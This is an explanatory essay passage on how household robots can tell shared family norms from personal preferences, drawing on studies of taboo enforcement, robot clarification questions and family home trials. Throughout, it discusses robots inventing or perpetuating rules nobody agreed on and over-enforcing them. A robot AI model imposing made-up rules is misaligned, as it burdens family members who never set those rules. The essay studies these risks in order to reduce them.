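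A household may also keep following a rule after the people who agreed on it stop caring about it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that can't discard outdated norms quickly may prolong them. One of its examples is training a system on children's stories, which may reflect parenting norms from ten or twenty years ago. The same could happen within one home. If Ana and Ben stop caring whether Chloe's phone is in the kitchen overnight, without saying so, but the robot still reminds her at ten, she will keep taking it down.

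### Rules that serve no purpose

Artificial agents can learn to enforce a pointless rule alongside a useful one. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put eight software agents at a time in a simulated field with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. An agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry, starting a hundred steps later. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the agent it hit.

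In some runs, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that then hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points. In other runs, a harmless berry was taboo as well, with the same penalties.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came so long after they ate it. A taboo on that berry helped them avoid it, and adding the pointless taboo helped them more. Groups with both taboos also earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, though only in the middle stages of training. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing agents that had broken no rule, while groups with both did not.

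Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, explain that silly rules help by giving agents practice at punishing violations. An agent that has learned to punish violations of one taboo can use that skill to enforce another, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately.

This result doesn't justify letting a household robot invent rules. The benefit came from practice at punishing, which a robot shouldn't do in a family, and each successful punishment still lowered the group's score by a net 20 points. The experiments also don't explain how false norms arise, because the researchers fixed the taboos in advance and rewarded agents for enforcing them. But they show that steady enforcement isn't evidence that a rule is useful. An agent can't tell the two taboos apart until it has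 learned which berry is poisonous.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and drop a real norm because it can't see the reason for it. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups customarily add ash to the pot when cooking maize. People in these groups generally can't explain the custom except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a potentially fatal disease. Suppose Ana and Ben tell Chloe off whenever she runs the kettle and the tumble dryer together. Running both may blow a fuse, or may have done so in their last flat. In either case, the robot should avoid running them at the same time and ask about the reason when it can.

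### What a robot's question can do to a norm

A robot that mistakes a norm for a preference may weaken the norm just by asking a helpful question. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 people in the United States videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers, one of which was running an experiment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would find it.

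Participants first rated knocking the computer over as clearly wrong, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of them then watched someone ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other half watched the same exchange, but with a request to knock the computer over. When participants answered the questions again, the second group's ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more than the first group's, both for the robot's view and for their own.

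In the dialogue systems that Jackson and Williams criticised, the robot asked for clarification as soon as it noticed an ambiguity, before considering whether the act was allowed. By asking which computer to knock over, it implied that it was willing to knock one over.

The researchers acknowledge that the person's request, or repeated exposure to the idea, could have caused the change instead of the robot's question. Participants may also have concluded that the computers weren't important after all. The study measured only ratings given straight after a video, so it can't show whether a robot would change what a family does over several months.

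Still, the result is a reason for the robot to word its questions carefully. If Chloe tells the robot to put her wet boots on the carpet and it asks "By the sofa or by the window?", it implies that boots on the carpet are fine. Jackson and Williams suggest three alternatives, which they had not yet tested: a question that draws attention to the norm, a refusal, and a rebuke. The question fits best when the robot is only fairly sure that there is a norm. "Don't shoes normally stay on the mat?" lets Chloe say that there is no such rule, or that her father has made an exception.

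An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that people may take a robot's silence or weak response to sexism as tacit approval. Wearing muddy trainers indoors matters much less, and a robot that commented on every lapse would be hard to live with. It can avoid endorsing a lapse by not helping with it.

### What researchers have tried in real homes

Robots have reminded families of rules at home, but the families chose those rules. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned reminders with ten families about things like brushing teeth and limiting screen time. They then left a wheeled robot in eight of the homes for about four days each. It gave 77 reminders, 49 of them triggered by camera images that indicated a good time.

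The robot mistakenly raised screen time with a boy who was reading a book with a friend, and gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother. The families weren't very annoyed, and the boy thought it was funny. But they had agreed on the rules beforehand, so they could tell at once that the robot had made a mistake. If the robot had worked out the rules for itself, the daughter might have assumed that the reminder was for her.

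Another boy moved most of his iPad time from the living room to upstairs, possibly to get away from the reminders. A robot that learned from what it saw in the living room could have recorded this as perfect compliance. A child in another family said the robot didn't motivate him much because it wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents".

Elsewhere, the robot had more influence, and five families felt that children were more receptive to its reminders than to their parents'. One mother, while arguing with her son about helping with dinner, jokingly asked the robot whether it had anything to say about family cooperation. It gave a short speech on the subject, which she appreciated. But if the robot gave Ana the same support for something only she wants, it would be presenting her preference to Chloe as a family rule.

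Other home studies have looked at different questions. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), many families reported that the robot took over some tasks that usually fall to parents. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes the design of an experiment in which people who care for older adults teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits to the Georgia Tech Aware Home. Neither study tests whether a robot can infer a house rule, or what happens to a family when it infers a false one. So far, the evidence that such mistakes can be self-confirming comes from simulations.

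### Weighing wishes and waiving norms

The label also determines how the robot should handle a disagreement. When two people's preferences conflict, it can weigh their reasons. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, designed a system that does this with a network of arguments. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 and may support or attack other arguments or the options themselves. Let *E* be the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers. If the option's base score is 0.5, its final strength is

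0.5 ± 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

with a plus sign if *E* is positive and a minus sign if it is negative.

In their example, a robot is testing an older person's balance and mobility and must decide whether to repeat tests that go wrong. The caregiver gives two reasons for repeating them: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The older person's one reason against repeating them is a lack of time. Each reason scores 0.5, so *E* for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating gets a strength of 0.6 and not repeating gets 0.4.

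Then the person loses their balance. This activates an argument against repeating the tests, based on the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6. *E* falls to −0.1, the strengths of repeating and not repeating become 0.495 and 0.505, and the robot decides not to repeat the tests. If the options tie, the robot can ask the users for more arguments.

The team worked through this one case on paper and has not tested the system with real users. They also warn that giving more weight to a caregiver's expertise could override the wishes of the person receiving care.

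A system like this would suit Ana and Ben's disagreement about the kitchen temperature but work badly for the shoe rule. Suppose Chloe wants to keep her trainers on and gives three reasons: she is late, the trainers are new, and the carpet needs cleaning anyway. Ana replies only that the family agreed on no shoes. If every reason scores 0.5, Chloe wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Even if Ana's reason scores the maximum of 1, Chloe wins by 0.6 to 0.4, so anyone who can think of enough excuses can override the norm.

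When a rule is a norm, the robot should ask who has the authority to waive it. Chloe's reasons still matter, but she has to put them to her parents. If Ben agrees, the robot should record an exception for that evening and leave the rule unchanged. If the robot instead treats a preference as a norm, for example by storing Ana's preference for 19 degrees in the kitchen as a house rule, it will ask her permission whenever Ben is cold. This gives her a veto over a temperature they should settle as equals.

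A robot's language model may also have its own leanings. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) generated 8,707 images of household scenes, each with several possible actions that favour different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. They tested ten models that roboticists use, not the leading general-purpose ones. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating what people were doing, and to neglect privacy.

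The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When a model already favoured that value, it chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the value conflicted with its default, it chose a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Even when the models had correctly identified which value an action served, they chose suitably only 16% to 29% of the time. Training on the benchmark raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%.

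A model that strongly favours accommodation might let Chloe keep her trainers on because she is the one in the room, even if it has been told to check with her parents. *Robot Values* barely tests this, though. Han and colleagues told the models that wrote the scenes not to make prior agreements or invisible preferences the only reason a choice was hard, and a household norm is often just such an agreement. Also, 61% of the images show only one person.

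### When asking is worth it

A guest is at the door, and the robot has to decide whether to ask them to take off their shoes. Suppose that breaking a real norm causes the family 10 units of annoyance, imposing a false one causes 4, and asking a resident causes 1. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the resident's answer would settle whether the norm exists and covers guests. If *p* is the probability that it does, applying the norm has an expected annoyance of 4 × (1 − *p*), and ignoring it has an expected annoyance of 10 × *p*. The table uses the two posteriors from the worked shoe example, before and after Chloe corrected a guest.

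| Probability of a norm | Apply it | Ignore it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.68 | 5.80 | **1.00** |
| 0.89 | **0.44** | 8.90 | 1.00 |

If the probability that taking off shoes is a shared norm is 58%, the robot should ask. At 89%, it should point the guest to the shoe rack. With these penalties, asking is the best choice whenever the probability is between 10% and 75%. If there is nobody to ask, the robot should apply the norm whenever the probability is above 29%, because breaking a real norm is much worse than imposing a false one.

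People can give wrong answers because they mishear, guess, or state a wish as a rule. If 10% of answers are wrong and the probability of a norm is 58%, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × (5.80 + 1.68), or 1.75, slightly more than applying the norm straight away. At 89%, asking is pointless because even a "no" would only lower the probability to 47%, still above the 29% threshold for applying the norm. The robot would need a second, independent "no", for instance from Ben, to lower the probability to 9% and change what it does.

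The table also counts each mistake only once, but a false norm can last much longer than a missing one. If the robot ignores a real norm, Ana will probably object on the first visit, for a loss of 10. If it imposes a false one, ten guests may take off their shoes before anybody mentions it, for a loss of 40. Applying the norm then has an expected loss of 16.8 if the probability that it is real is 0.58, and 4.4 if the probability is 0.89. If the answer is reliable, asking has the lowest expected loss in both cases, even though the robot was nearly certain in the second. The robot can ask at breakfast instead of while a guest is waiting, and use the answer for every later visit.

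### Keeping mistakes small

When a robot mistakes a habit or preference for a shared norm, the harm depends on what it does about it. If it needlessly wipes its own wheels at the door, it wastes a few seconds. With a penalty of 0.2 for that mistake, wiping is worthwhile at a 0.58 probability that the norm is real, without asking anyone. Wrongly telling a guest what to do is worse, so the robot can follow a suspected norm itself with much less certainty than it needs to apply the norm to other people.

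The same reasoning favours a narrow scope until there is more evidence. If the robot has seen only residents take their shoes off, it can store the rule for residents and leave open whether it applies to guests. A guest may then walk across the carpet in shoes. As a compromise, the robot could tell the guest, "The family usually take their shoes off here." That is true whether or not there is a norm, and it leaves the decision to the guest. Most guests will then take their shoes off, though, so the robot must not count their behaviour as evidence that the rule applies to guests.

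When the robot has to act before it knows whether something is a shared norm or a personal preference, it should choose an action that people can easily undo. For example, it can put a stray mug on the counter instead of in the dishwasher, or hang a coat on a chair instead of packing it away.

The robot can test a rule it has been enforcing by stopping its reminders for a couple of weeks and seeing what people do. If Ben's mug ends up back on the draining board and nobody comments, the robot's reminders probably created the windowsill "rule". This test is gentler than moving people's belongings around, but the robot should skip it for anything that involves safety.

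The robot will eventually get something wrong, and it helps if the family can see the mistake. In the study by Xu and colleagues, families seemed most frustrated that the robot often failed silently, for example when it didn't reach its charging dock and nobody noticed until the battery was flat. A false rule can go unnoticed too. The robot could keep a list the family can read, showing each rule it follows, whom the rule applies to and where it came from. Ben might then find "Mugs go on the windowsill (everyone)" and cross it out.

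After that, the robot has to move his mug back and also tell Chloe, and any guest it has instructed, that there was never such a rule. Otherwise they will go on following it and passing it on. The robot should delete the evidence that its own reminders produced, so that it doesn't infer the same rule again. It should also change only what it has learned was wrong. Ben has told it that his mug can go anywhere, but Ana still wants hers on the windowsill.
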